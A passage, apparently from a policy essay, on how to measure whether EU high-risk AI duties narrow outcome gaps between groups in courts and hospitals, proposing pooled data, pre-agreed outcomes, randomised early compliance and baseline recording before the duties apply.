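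A similar study in health care would have to combine results from many hospitals, because a hospital with few minority patients would learn little from its own results. The researchers would need to agree in advance which outcomes and groups matter most, since testing dozens of combinations will produce some apparent improvements by chance.

This kind of study will be harder to run in the EU after its high-risk duties take effect, because the duties will apply to new systems in every member country on the same day. Older systems used by public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, but comparing them with new ones would be misleading if the best-funded courts bought new systems first. Governments could improve the evidence by paying randomly chosen courts and hospitals to comply early. At a minimum, courts should begin recording outcomes by group before December 2027, and hospitals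 before August 2028, because otherwise nobody will be able to tell how large the gaps were before the duties applied.
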